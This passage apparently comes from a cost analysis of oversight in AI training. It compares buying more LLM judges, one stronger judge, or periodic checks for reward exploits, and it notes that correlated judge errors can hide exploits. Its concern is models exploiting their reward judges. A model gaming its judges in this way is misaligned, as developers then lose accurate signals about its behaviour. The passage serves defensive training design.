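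Six more judges would cost about $1,530, roughly the price of one of these six checks. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.39, going from three judges to nine would raise the effective number from 1.7 to 2.2, but it wouldn't reveal an error that all nine make. The checks are probably the better purchase unless the developer already has enough of them to catch an exploit early.

Paying for a better judge is harder to rule out. One judge at 6 cents per verdict would cost $4,600 and leave enough for three checks of 300 outputs, one every 100 steps. In experiments at Scale AI, replacing a weak training judge with a strong one greatly reduced exploitation. A developer whose cheap judges are weak might therefore reasonably accept fewer checks to get a stronger judge.
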